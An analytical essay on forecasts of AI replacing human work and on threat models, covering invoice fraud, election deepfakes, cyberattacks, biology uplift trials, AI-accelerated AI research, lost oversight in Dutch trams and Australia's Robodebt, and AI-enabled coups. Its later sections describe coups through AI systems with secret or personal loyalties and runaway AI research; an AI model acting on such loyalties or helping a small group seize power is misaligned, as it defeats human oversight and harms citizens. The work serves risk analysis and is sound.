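A forecaster can also make both mistakes at once. Suppose a consultant tells the invoice office in 2024 that its data clerks are safe until 2030 because no software will read handwritten invoices before then. Software can read them by 2026. Meanwhile, the suppliers have switched to electronic invoices, so the account clerks lose most of their work too. The consultant underestimated the software and failed to foresee that the account clerks would lose work, and a better estimate of the software would have corrected only the first error.

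Of the five settled forecasts in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), one was right. It was about ability, predicting that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The misses included another forecast about ability, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and forecasts that radiologists would be obsolete and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five forecasts chosen for being high-profile prove little, but they fit Todd's finding that company leaders were often right about the direction but too early.

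Todd's results therefore give readers a reason to expect more of AI by any given date, but not to believe a particular list of jobs it will replace. They also weaken the argument that a role is safe because AI cannot do some part of it, since that argument depends on a forecast that AI will remain unable to do that part.

### Firms with no jobs to replace

Exposure studies and most forecasts start from an employer who already has staff and decides which of their tasks to automate, but a new firm has no staff to replace. In *How AI Will Erase Entire Industries Without Automating Them*, Romero (2026) argues that companies gain little by fitting AI into work designed for people, and that firms built around AI from the start will matter more. Romero's example is Nat Eliason, a writer and entrepreneur who was trying to build a "zero-man company".

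Romero takes the idea from Oks, who argued that phones ended bank tellers' jobs by removing the reason to visit a branch. But a firm built around AI doesn't have to make a task unnecessary. Customers may want the same service as before and buy it from a company with fewer people.

Suppose a new wholesaler uses electronic orders and invoices from its first day and employs one person to deal with queries. It undercuts an older wholesaler, which loses a third of its trade and therefore receives a third fewer invoices. The older firm's office work falls from 240 hours a week to 160, and two of its six clerks lose their jobs, although the firm never bought any software. The firm's records would show only that it lost customers, not that technology caused the loss.

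Evidence from 2026 shows more new firms, and smaller ones, but not yet many companies without workers. Esposito and Zhang, whose employer micro1 supplies human experts to AI developers, cite research that found over 10 per cent more new firms in industries where AI can help most with starting a business. Another study found about 20 per cent more start-ups in industries exposed to AI. These start-ups were smaller than before, but total employment in those industries grew. They may be smaller because AI lets them operate with fewer staff, or because it encouraged people with modest plans to start a business. In payroll data up to early 2026, new workplaces in exposed industries did not create more jobs than others.

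Computing is an encouraging precedent. American firms that first hired staff in 1978 or later gained 43 million jobs by 1998, while older firms lost 5.7 million. By then the newer firms employed 42 per cent of workers. If the new firms that emerge with AI hire in the same way, they may replace the jobs lost at older ones. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), argue that even human-level AI does not promise an organisation without people.

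### Observations that would favour each side

Data on total employment will not settle the dispute soon. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a sudden jump in AI's efficiency immediately cuts paid hours by 4.6 per cent, which the data rule out. If the same gain spreads over seven years, hours fall by only about 0.2 per cent before recovering, which is too small to detect in payroll statistics. The table lists signs that are more useful.

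| What to watch | Favours the argument from history | Favours those who expect AI to be different |
|---|---|---|
| New firms in exposed industries | They add staff as their sales grow | Their sales grow but their staff does not |
| New occupations such as clinical AI supervisor | Employers keep hiring for them after several better models have come out | Employers stop hiring once the next models can do the work |
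| Open-ended research by AI agents | Reviewers keep rejecting the papers | Reviewers accept them as often as papers by people |
| AI companies' own research | In 2028 they still need more human researchers to move faster | Progress speeds up without more researchers |

Hiring by new firms is the most informative of these for workers in general, but it takes the longest to observe. A start-up with four employees in 2026 may have four hundred by 2031, or it may still have four and serve as many customers as a company of four hundred does now.

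## Threat models as forecasts of substitution

If four people can run a company that used to need four hundred, a few criminals can run a fraud that used to need a gang. People who study the dangers of AI describe such worries in threat models, which set out who could cause a harm, by what steps, and what now stops them. Often the obstacle is a shortage of suitable people, and the author predicts that AI will make up for it. Such a threat model is a substitution forecast, and it can go wrong in the same ways as a forecast that a technology will replace clerks.

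A gang that defrauds companies with false invoices needs five things: knowledge of how companies approve payments, skilled labour to produce a convincing invoice, time to spend hours finding out who each company's suppliers are, coordination among members without any of them informing on the others, and each member's willingness to commit a crime. The table shows what would probably change if AI supplied each of these.

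| Scarce input | What AI would do | Early sign | Defence that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Explain what only experts could explain | More people make plausible plans | Limit what AI systems will explain |
| Skilled labour | Do work that takes training | Beginners produce competent work | Control tools, materials and access to the AI |
| Time | Repeat known work at little cost | Familiar crimes reach victims who used to be too small to bother with | Repair known weaknesses quickly |
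| Coordination | Replace accomplices | Large operations with few members | Look for traces of the operation, since there are fewer informers |
| Willingness | Do what people would refuse to do | Fewer refusals and leaks | Limit who can give the AI orders |

Suppose a police adviser predicts that AI will replace a gang's forger, and tells companies to expect better-looking invoices and to buy software that detects AI-written text. The gang's invoices were already good enough, but it lacked the time to send more. With AI, it sends the same kind of invoice to thousands of small firms that had never received one. The adviser sees no improvement in the forgeries and reports that AI has made no difference.

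Most of the evidence so far concerns knowledge, skilled labour and time. Willingness matters most to rulers and companies whose staff might refuse an order. The next section discusses such refusal as a check on power.

### Election fakes and their other victims

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation "the most severe short-term risk the world faces" and said AI was amplifying them. Many headlines about that year's elections carried the same forecast. The forecast assumed that convincing fakes had been rare because they took skill to make, and that AI would now supply that skill.

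Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan tested this in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They took every case that *WIRED* had collected from elections around the world in 2024, identified what the AI was used for, and estimated what similar content would have cost without it. Half of the uses were not deceptive. The deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI, so the need for skilled labour had not been holding anybody back. They concluded that it is more useful to ask why people want misinformation than how others produce it. The security writer Bruce Schneier agrees, arguing in *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election* that people share political material partly to signal which side they are on.

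The year's best-known American fake was a phone message imitating President Biden's voice. PolitiFact reported that the magician who made the audio said it took 20 minutes and cost $1. The political consultant who commissioned it faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, and nobody made another such fake on that scale. AI had removed almost all the cost of making the recording but had not reduced the legal risk of using it. Two of the most damaging false stories of that autumn, about migrants eating pets and about hurricane relief, spread without much help from AI.

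The 78 cases are limited evidence. Journalists could collect only the fakes they heard about, so a voice message sent privately to a few hundred voters would probably be missing. Kapoor and Narayanan had already predicted that AI would not cause a misinformation apocalypse. Nobody measured how many votes the fakes changed. Daniel Schiff, who studies political deepfakes, told PolitiFact that they had seemed quite effective at stirring up hostility between parties.

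*Generative Propaganda* (2025) reports that influencers and political consultants tend to make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote their own side, because hidden attacks carry legal and reputational risks. Whether the content spreads depends heavily on its social context. If that is right, poor video was never the main obstacle, and the much better video tools of 2026 will not transform elections on their own. But the study also found hostile uses of AI that did not involve deceptive likenesses, which a count of deepfakes would miss.

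Meanwhile deepfakes were harming other people. Deeptrace, a company that tracked them, reported in 2019 that 96 per cent of those it found online were pornographic, and nearly all of these showed women who had not consented. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, identified 13 AI-made videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. Better detection may explain some of the increase, but it is unlikely to explain a rise of that size.

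A shortage of skilled labour did limit the making of sexual fakes. A political fake usually has to persuade people, whereas a sexual one humiliates its victim even if every viewer knows it is false. Its maker doesn't need an audience of voters or a favourable social context. The victims are also less able to respond than a political candidate, who has press officers and lawyers.

Fraudsters need to convince only one person at a time, and they can profit from many small successes. AI is making scams more convincing across languages, easier to run in large numbers and much cheaper, according to Sophos (2026), a company that sells security products and so benefits when people are alarmed. Scammers can also use interest in AI to attract victims. In one case Sophos describes, months of AI-themed lessons drew a British victim into a fake investment platform.

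A government that relied on the election forecast would have watched political advertising and news sites and found few of these victims there. The forecast exaggerated the danger to voters and drew attention away from people already being harmed.

### Cyberattacks with familiar methods

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre forecast that AI would increase the number and impact of intrusions in the period to 2027, mainly by improving existing methods. This was more cautious than the view of many people who worried about AI and hacking, who expected new kinds of attack.

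That forecast has held up well. The agency has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers take software that security firms built to test their clients' defences and run it with cheap open models, or with commercial models through stolen or resold access. Compared with unaided human attackers, these tools work faster, search exhaustively, learn immediately from their failures and cost little to run. But none of the weaknesses they exploit is new, and the agency says ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen.

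AI has mostly replaced attackers' time. A company may have left a password key on a public server for years without harm because no criminal had the patience to look there. An AI agent can find it in minutes. A security manager watching for unfamiliar attacks would have seen none and might have concluded that the danger was exaggerated, just as it was growing. The correct response is routine work: companies have to find their forgotten keys and install updates sooner. The attacks are at least noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the agency warns that later tools may be quieter.

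The NCSC's forecast that only highly capable states would be able to make full use of AI in advanced operations in the near term looks shakier. On 1 December 2026 KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reported that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, a simulated network in which the testers had planted no flaw. The NCSC called it a significant step up. A simulated network differs from a company's live one, but a model that finds its own way in gives an attacker skill as well as patience.

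Criminals also seem to be getting skills from AI. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that 67.3 per cent had used AI to write malware (Mishcon de Reya, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, 2026). The sample includes only people Anthropic caught, and the figure does not show how many of them could have written the malware without AI.

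Defenders use the same technology to look for flaws in their own software, and for them the scarce input has changed. In early November Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said that large suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the volunteers and companies behind Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month.

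British officials said at the same time that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the rise in discoveries. Attackers may need some months to catch up, or many of the newly found flaws may be of little use to them.

Finding a software flaw protects nobody until a maintainer repairs it and customers install the fix. A forecast that AI would remove the shortage of people who can find flaws was right about finding them, but it left out the maintainers, who now have far more to repair, often without pay.

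### Novices in a laboratory

In the best-known threat model in biology, AI gives untrained people with bad intentions the knowledge they lack. By 2025 AI models were outscoring specialists on written tests, and the worry was that a beginner with a chatbot would become as dangerous as an expert.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial to test this in a physical laboratory. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of the time. Each person worked without a teacher for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent) completed all three core tasks, which was the trial's main measure.

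Specialists and superforecasters had predicted 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without, or about 21 people and nine people. They overestimated novices in general and greatly overestimated the AI.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting it. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks and got further through most of the steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. The results therefore suggest a modest benefit.

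On computer-based biology problems like those in one 2026 study, by contrast, AI did replace expert knowledge. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts without AI on three of the four sets where a comparison was possible, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The AI models alone often did better than the novices using them.

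Together the trials indicate that by mid-2025 AI could supply much of the knowledge but little of the hands-on skill, which people still had to acquire by practice. However, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites an analysis that considers the barrier of practical skill overstated. Hong and colleagues' data give that view some support, since both groups did much better than expected on one task that the trial's designers had thought would depend on such skill. The trial left out obtaining materials and equipment, which would be a further obstacle for a real novice.

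Few other trials are large enough to settle the question. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists earlier laboratory studies with only eight and ten participants. The AI developer Reflection tested one of its recent models by having people write plans, with no laboratory work, and found no statistically significant result. Its laboratory trials of more capable models are at an early stage, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

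Reassuring forecasts based on novices in 2025 could also turn out to be wrong. The review points out that AI may help people with some university training more than it helps novices, because people with training can ask better questions and recognise bad answers. Researchers have also connected AI models to equipment that carries out experiments. If a defence depends on hands-on skill remaining scarce, someone should regularly check whether it still is, using current models and people who aren't complete beginners.

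### Writing code and choosing experiments

In another threat model, an AI company uses AI to do the research that produces better AI, and progress may become too fast for governments, or even the company itself, to control. The scarce input is AI researchers' labour, but researchers do several kinds of work, and forecasters who treat these as one kind can be badly wrong about when this could happen.

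Suppose a research project takes ten weeks: five for writing code, three for running experiments on expensive computers, and two for choosing the experiments and interpreting the results.

| | Code | Experiments | Choosing and interpreting | Total weeks | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do everything | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| AI writes code ten times faster | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 5.5 | 1.8 times |
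| AI also chooses, ten times faster, and needs half as much computing | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 4.5 times |

A tenfold improvement in coding less than doubles the speed of the research. The gain is larger when AI also takes over the research choices, because good choices save computing time.

In reality, substitution has gone furthest in coding. AI writes nearly all new code at Anthropic, as described earlier, and in the second quarter of 2026 the company's staff added eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Research output may not have grown as much, but Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that coding agents alone must have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as useful as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

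Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 programming sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and found that people typically made most decisions about what to do, while Claude made most decisions about how to do it. In September Anthropic also began to publish an estimate of the share of its AI research and development that AI performs, one of three measures in its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. By that estimate, Claude "led" 26 per cent of the work in August, up from about 1 per cent early in the year, and took some part in more than 90 per cent. Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the work, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The company relied on ratings by its own models, so the trend is probably more reliable than the exact share.

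*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is the best test of choosing experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight open-ended problems typical of AI research and recruited 24 experts. The person or model under test could only propose experiments and interpret the results, while one fixed AI agent wrote all the code. Every attempt was limited to 40 hours on a single powerful chip. Jaffe and Sherburn compared how much computing time each model needed to match the best human attempt.

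Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert, with a plausible range from 1.15 to 4.4. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human attempt. The efficiency of leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Measured by final score, regardless of the computing time used, progress was much slower, with a doubling every 14.6 months.

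These results cover only some of the choices a researcher makes. Jaffe and Sherburn supplied the problems, so they did not test whether a model can tell which problems are worth solving. Most real research also lacks a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from an earlier model, Opus 5.0, its efficiency fell by about half, though with only four problems this could be chance. The models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from a lucky run.

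Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas. They found no truly new component in the models' 540 final submissions, but they found none in the experts' submissions either, so the result is not strong evidence that people are still essential. The problems may not have called for invention, or 40 hours may be too short for it.

People who treat the share of code written by AI as the share of research done by AI will expect runaway progress too early. The same evidence can also mislead people into waiting for a fully autonomous AI researcher before they worry. They will notice too late, because in the ten-week example most of the speed-up comes while people are still choosing which problem to work on. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their measurements into an existing forecasting model, its median date for superhuman AI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation,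 but it shows how much the forecast depends on how quickly AI learns to choose problems.

### Six questions for a threat model

The misses in earlier sections had a small number of causes, and each suggests a question.

1. Which human input keeps this harm rare today, and how do we know that it is scarce?
2. What older threat is the author picturing, and what could AI do that the older one could not?
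3. If the input cost almost nothing, how much more of the harm would people attempt, and against whom?
4. What would people still have to do, and who would do it?
5. Could the harm arrive by a route that avoids the obstacle altogether?
6. What should we see, and by what date, if the forecast is right?

A security salesman might visit the wholesaler's office at the end of 2026 and warn that within two years criminals will use AI to imitate the managing director's voice and order a clerk to pay a false invoice. He might then recommend software that detects artificial voices.

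Gangs have been sending e-mails in a director's name for years, without imitating anyone's voice. The salesman assumes that they lack a good voice mimic, but they are more likely to lack time, because someone has to learn who supplies each firm, what it buys and when its bills fall due. The wholesaler can check this by asking its bank or trade association which firms have been cheated. If nearly all were large, the research probably took too long to be worth doing for small ones.

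The older threat is a con artist on the telephone, who can deceive one person at a time. An AI agent could write to hundreds of firms over several months, in any language, posing as an ordinary supplier.

Lower research costs can increase the number of attacks and change who is targeted. Suppose a gang member spends five hours researching each firm, at $20 an hour, and one firm in 400 pays. Each success costs the gang $40,000, so it pursues only firms that might pay more than that. If AI does the research for $2 a firm and the success rate stays the same, each success costs $800. The wholesaler, whose typical invoice is a few thousand dollars, then becomes worth pursuing.

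The gang still needs someone to open a bank account and move the money before the bank freezes it. AI does not make that person more willing to risk prison, so the payment remains a good place to stop the fraud. The wholesaler's account clerks will also have more suspicious invoices to query, which the salesman has not mentioned.

The wholesaler is about to buy the program that reads invoices. If it sets the program to pay any invoice that matches an order, a criminal who has broken into a supplier's e-mail can send an invoice that matches a real order but has different bank details. The criminal doesn't need to deceive a clerk, by voice or in writing, so the voice detector won't catch the fraud.

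A better forecast is that by the end of 2028 firms of the wholesaler's size will regularly receive tailored false invoices, mostly with changed bank details. The wholesaler can count these attempts each quarter and compare its figures with those of other small firms. If by then the attempts are still rare, or still go mainly to large companies, time was not what limited them.

The revised forecast leads to a different, cheaper defence. Before anyone changes a supplier's bank details, a clerk rings the supplier on the number already in the file, and the office holds the first payment to a new account for a few days. The salesman exaggerated the danger from artificial voices and missed the danger from the wholesaler's own software. He also overlooked the protection the office already gets from a data clerk who types in every invoice and knows what the regular suppliers usually charge.

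## Oversight that came with another job

The wholesaler pays its data clerks to type invoices, and they notice the odd ones as they type. This is by-product oversight, checking that happens only because a person is there doing another job. Bank tellers provide it when they spot a suspicious withdrawal, and so does a caretaker who walks past the bicycle shed.

Forecasters usually leave out oversight that people do as part of another job when they predict what a machine will replace. Task lists such as O\*NET omit it, as the earlier invoice office example showed. Listing everyone's hours before and after the change does not reveal it either, because a clerk who spots a duplicate invoice while typing spends no extra time doing so.

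The loss also shows up later than the saving, and in a different account. Suppose the three data clerks together cost $150,000 a year, and each catches one duplicate invoice a month, worth $1,000 on average. When the program replaces them, the wage bill falls by $150,000 at once, and the wholesaler starts paying $36,000 a year for goods it has already paid for. The program may still be worth buying, but the manager sees only the saving, because the people who would have reported the duplicates have left.

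### Dutch trams without conductors

Until the 1960s almost every Dutch tram and bus had someone on board who sold and checked tickets. Operators replaced these staff with machines because machines were cheaper, according to *Fare dodging and the strong arm of the law* (Bijleveld, 2007). According to *Crime prevention that works* (van Andel, 1988), a study for the Dutch Ministry of Justice, operators removed the conductors in 1963 and drivers took over the tickets. In 1966 the operators brought in automatic ticket-stamping machines. New trams had several doors, so passengers could board without passing the driver, and having a valid ticket became each passenger's own responsibility.

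Tickets were still sold and stamped, but nobody was watching the passengers any more. Fare-dodging rose, and by most accounts vandalism and aggression did too. In 1983 the Minister of Justice set up a committee on petty crime, which concluded that people commit many minor offences simply because they have the opportunity. It recommended putting staff back where machines had left nobody in charge, an idea van Andel calls "occupational surveillance".

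In December 1984 the transport minister announced two measures. On buses, every passenger would again have to walk past the driver and show or buy a ticket. For trams and the metro, the operators in Amsterdam, Rotterdam and The Hague could hire about 1,200 young people for three years to inspect tickets, help passengers and keep order. The operators hired about one applicant in ten, because many lacked the social skills for the job, and trained them for two or three months.

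Van Andel compared random ticket counts from 1985, before the measures took full effect, with counts from November 1986. The table gives the percentage of passengers without a valid ticket.

| | Amsterdam | Rotterdam | The Hague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trams | 17.7 → 9.0 | 5.8 → 3.7 | 13.7 → 9.5 |
| Metro | 23.5 → 6.5 | 4.0 → 2.6 | none |
| Buses | 9.2 → 1.7 | 3.8 → 1.3 | 14.1 → 2.4 |

Buses improved by the largest proportion in every city, although the bus companies hired no inspectors and only made passengers board past the driver again. Oversight was much cheaper when added to the job of a driver who was already there than when people were hired to do it. The new boarding rule cost 6.1 million guilders a year, mostly because buses stood longer at stops and some routes needed extra buses, and it brought in 3.6 million in fares. The inspectors cost 49 million and brought in between 14.5 and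 16.5 million in fares, fines and avoided damage, about a third of their cost.

An operator looking only at its own accounts in 1963 may therefore have been right to let the conductors go. The inspectors did not cover their cost, even if the 21 million guilders the state saved in unemployment benefits is counted as income. The case for them rests on benefits van Andel describes but does not put a money value on. In 1985, 11 per cent of passengers said they had seen someone attacked or harassed in the previous three months, and a year later 3 per cent did. Tram drivers did not feel safer, but they felt less lonely. The share of passengers who regularly asked staff questions on board rose from 9 to 28 per cent.

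The inspectors also did not do everything the conductor had done. In Amsterdam they got on and off trams at random, which worked well for catching fare-dodgers because nobody knew where they would be. In The Hague they rode the whole route in pairs but could not impose fines, and passengers without a ticket waited for the next tram. Yet passengers felt the gain in safety most where staff stayed, on the trams in The Hague and in Rotterdam's metro stations. A conductor who stays on the tram and checks every ticket can both catch fare-dodgers and make passengers feel safer.

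### How much the conductors explain

The evidence that the inspectors reduced fare-dodging is fairly good. Bijleveld notes that van Andel's study was not a true experiment and that the operators were taking other measures at the same time. But the counts fell in all three cities, and they fell least on Rotterdam's trams and metro, which already had many inspectors and little fare-dodging, and on The Hague's trams, where the staff had no power to fine.

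The evidence on vandalism is weaker. Repair costs showed no consistent trend, and Amsterdam had meanwhile replaced its padded seats, which people slashed, with hard polyester ones. The best comparison covered two nearly identical Amsterdam tram lines for three weeks. Trams on the line without inspectors took about 15 per cent longer to clean, though inspectors were on the other line only 29 per cent of the time. Graffiti inside Rotterdam's metro stations fell by roughly 30 per cent, but the number of broken windows at street-level shelters doubled in the same period, so some of the vandals may have moved to the shelters.

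The weakest claim is that removing the conductors caused the trouble. Nobody ran a comparison in the 1960s. Petty crime was also growing across the Netherlands in places that had never had conductors, and Bijleveld notes that researchers have hardly studied the link with vandalism.

Amsterdam later brought conductors back, and by January 1994 they worked on five tram lines. Van Burik's (1995) evaluation of their return to line 7, *Evaluatie van de terugkeer van de conducteur op lijn 7*, reports that 14.1 per cent of passengers on lines without conductors travelled without a valid ticket in 1993, compared with 1.1 per cent on the five lines with them in 1994. This comparison slightly overstates the conductors' effect, because it covers different lines in different years and passengers also had to board past either the driver or the conductor. After a year, 64 per cent of passengers on line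 7 said they felt safer, but 68 per cent had said beforehand that they expected to.

Since then the conductor's official task has shrunk again, as passengers can pay with a bank card when they board and look up routes on their phones. Vervoerregio's *Een beter serviceconcept voor alle reizigers*, a position paper by Amsterdam's regional transport authority, describes the staff's main function as now providing safety and preventing fare-dodging. Oversight, which began as a by-product of the job, is now the main reason for having conductors. The authority no longer intends to require a permanent conductor on particular lines, and wants the operator, GVB, to spread its staff across the network. In July 2026 GVB's works council was alarmed at the prospect of trams without conductors, according to Drimble's *Geen conducteur meer in sommige trams?* (2026).

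Some evidence supports GVB. *Advies over het Actieplan Sociale Veiligheid GVB 2025* (Reizigers Advies Raad, 2024) reports that fare-dodging on Amsterdam trams without conductors fell from 6.2 to 1.9 per cent. Passengers' representatives called the drop spectacular and could not explain it. Easier payment may be part of the reason, in which case newer technology has undone some of the harm caused by older technology. Having staff on board does not always prevent violence, either. The national railway still has conductors, and *Rail union demands action on violence against train staff* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that its staff recorded 2,672 cases of aggression and violence in 2023 and 6,442 in 2025. Better reporting may explain some of that increase, but ticket checks themselves start fights. In 2003 the railway estimated that fare-dodging lay behind about 60 per cent of the violence on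 its trains.

### Robodebt and the missing officers

Australia lost a check on welfare debts when it automated the job that included it. The people who automated the job counted the check only as a cost. The Department of Human Services paid benefits that depended on what a person earned each fortnight, and it suspected many recipients of earning more than they declared. Before automation, its officers investigated about 20,000 of these files a year, according to the overview of the official inquiry reproduced in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). An officer contacted the recipient, read the file and could require the employer to supply details before deciding whether there was a debt.

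From 2015 the department moved to an automated scheme, which the public called Robodebt. It treated the income that employers had reported to the tax office as correct, even when neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed it. According to the inquiry's account, reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, the department gave recipients a gross income figure and a period, which might not be the period they had worked. Recipients had to disprove these details themselves or face a debt and possibly a 10 per cent penalty.

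When the scheme lacked fortnightly figures, it spread a person's income evenly over the period. Suppose, in an invented example with simplified rules, that a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150. Three people each earn $20,800 in a year, claim the benefit for 13 of its 26 fortnights, declare no earnings and receive the full $500. Averaging gives each of them an income of $800 a fortnight, which is $650 above the threshold. By that calculation, each was overpaid $325 a fortnight, or $4,225 over the 13 fortnights.

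| | Earned per fortnight while claiming | Earned per fortnight otherwise | True debt | Debt by averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student who claimed, then worked | $0 | $1,600 | $0 | $4,225 |
| Worker with a steady job | $800 | $800 | $4,225 | $4,225 |
| Worker who claimed only while working | $1,600 | $0 | $6,500 | $4,225 |

The student was honest and owes nothing. The third person should have had no benefit and wrongly keeps $2,275. An officer who asked for payslips would have told the three apart in minutes, but all three have the same annual total. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on averaging for the inquiry, noted on the site Austaxpolicy that the method assumes stable earnings through the year, which is unlikely for people in irregular work and especially for students, whose academic year does not match the tax year.

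The scheme raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. That is around $4,000 each. The department saved less labour than it expected because recipients had questions. For certain periods its letters carried no telephone number, and it had to hire short-term staff who lacked the expertise to handle the inquiries, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

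A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on the Robodebt scheme in July 2023. It found that the scheme was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", words Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted that day in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The Commission saw signs of misfeasance in public office, the civil wrong of an official knowingly misusing power. In a sealed chapter, it also referred several people for possible prosecution, according to JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023).

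Automation was only part of the cause, because ministers and senior officials chose to drop the checks. Officers had sometimes averaged incomes before 2015, and a computer could have waited for payslips as easily as a person. But the checks were slow, dull work, so they looked like the obvious thing to automate. A forecast in 2015 that software would replace the compliance officers would have been largely right, but would have left out the honest students those officers had been protecting.

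### People who can refuse

An officer who must approve a debt can also refuse. Staff can object to an order, carry it out slowly, tell a journalist or resign. Job descriptions don't include these checks, and an organisation loses them when it replaces the staff, whether or not it means to.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the most alarming version in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Seizing a country has always required many helpers, such as soldiers to hold the streets and officials to run the ministries, and the attempt fails if enough of them refuse. If AI can do their work, a handful of people might seize power without wide support. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes three ways this could happen. Leaders could deploy AI systems that are loyal to them personally and not to the law. Someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that other people then use. Or a small group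 could have sole access to the AI that is best at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and states have served people tolerably well partly because they could not run without them. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes, clerks and soldiers has a practical reason to keep them healthy and fairly content. Competing firms and governments will replace people wherever AI is cheaper, which will weaken that reason even if nobody intends it. Laws and elections might remain, but governments would have less practical reason to heed them. Governments that live on oil revenue are a rough test, since they need little from their taxpayers. Many of them are undemocratic, but Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, still is one.

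The two arguments differ on how much the danger depends on someone intending it, and they call for different precautions. Rules about who may command military AI would help against a coup but would do little about thousands of separate decisions to automate offices.

An unlawful scheme is more likely to leak when it needs more people. Suppose it needs 200, and each has a 1 per cent chance of telling a journalist, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one does is 87 per cent. If AI cuts the number of people to five, the chance falls to 5 per cent. One person is enough for a leak, but stopping a scheme by refusing to take part usually takes either a great many people or the right few.

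### How often people do refuse

Both papers' arguments need human staff to behave better than history suggests they do. The historian Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) follows a battalion of nearly 500 German reserve policemen in occupied Poland. In July 1942 their commander ordered them to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of the village of Józefów, and offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen stepped forward at once. Others dropped out during the day, but Browning estimates that at least 80 per cent of those told to shoot continued until about 1,500 people were dead.

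The policemen's distress did affect their commanders. In later massacres they gave much of the shooting to auxiliaries recruited from Soviet prisoners of war, and used the policemen mostly to round up victims. So the policemen's reluctance meant that their commanders had to find other men to do the shooting. Commanders who have a machine that will do the work don't face even that difficulty.

Robodebt is a milder, more typical case. Nobody in the department had to do anything violent, and each person handled a small part of the scheme. Catherine Holmes, who led the inquiry, wrote of how far public servants had gone to oblige ministers who wanted savings. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), the department continued the scheme despite heavy public criticism at the end of 2016, and announced only in November 2019 that it would stop raising debts solely on averaged income.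 Front-line officers might have resisted if they had still been deciding each case, but the senior officials who remained could also have resisted and mostly did not.

People seem more likely to refuse an order that is plainly a crime, such as firing on a crowd in their own capital, than one that arrives as a form to process. If so, replacing soldiers would remove a stronger check than replacing clerks. Officials can also resist lawful, popular policies, for example by dragging out a reform they dislike, so there is some benefit in having staff who do as an elected government asks.

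AI systems could in principle refuse as well. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train them to turn down requests to help with a coup, and a well-trained system might be more dependable than the policemen at Józefów. But its developer, or a government that controls the developer, would decide what it refuses, and whoever controls it can change that for every copy at once. Forethought, the research group that published the coups paper, notes in *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* that making AI reliably do what its user wants does not help if the user is staging the coup.

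### Records instead of witnesses

An automated system can leave better evidence than people do. An officer may treat some claimants more harshly than others without leaving a trace, but a program applies one rule to everyone, and people can read that rule. Once lawyers had shown that averaging could not prove a debt, the same argument applied to hundreds of thousands of people. If AI agents kept a full log of their instructions and actions, an investigator might learn more from the log than from officials' memories.

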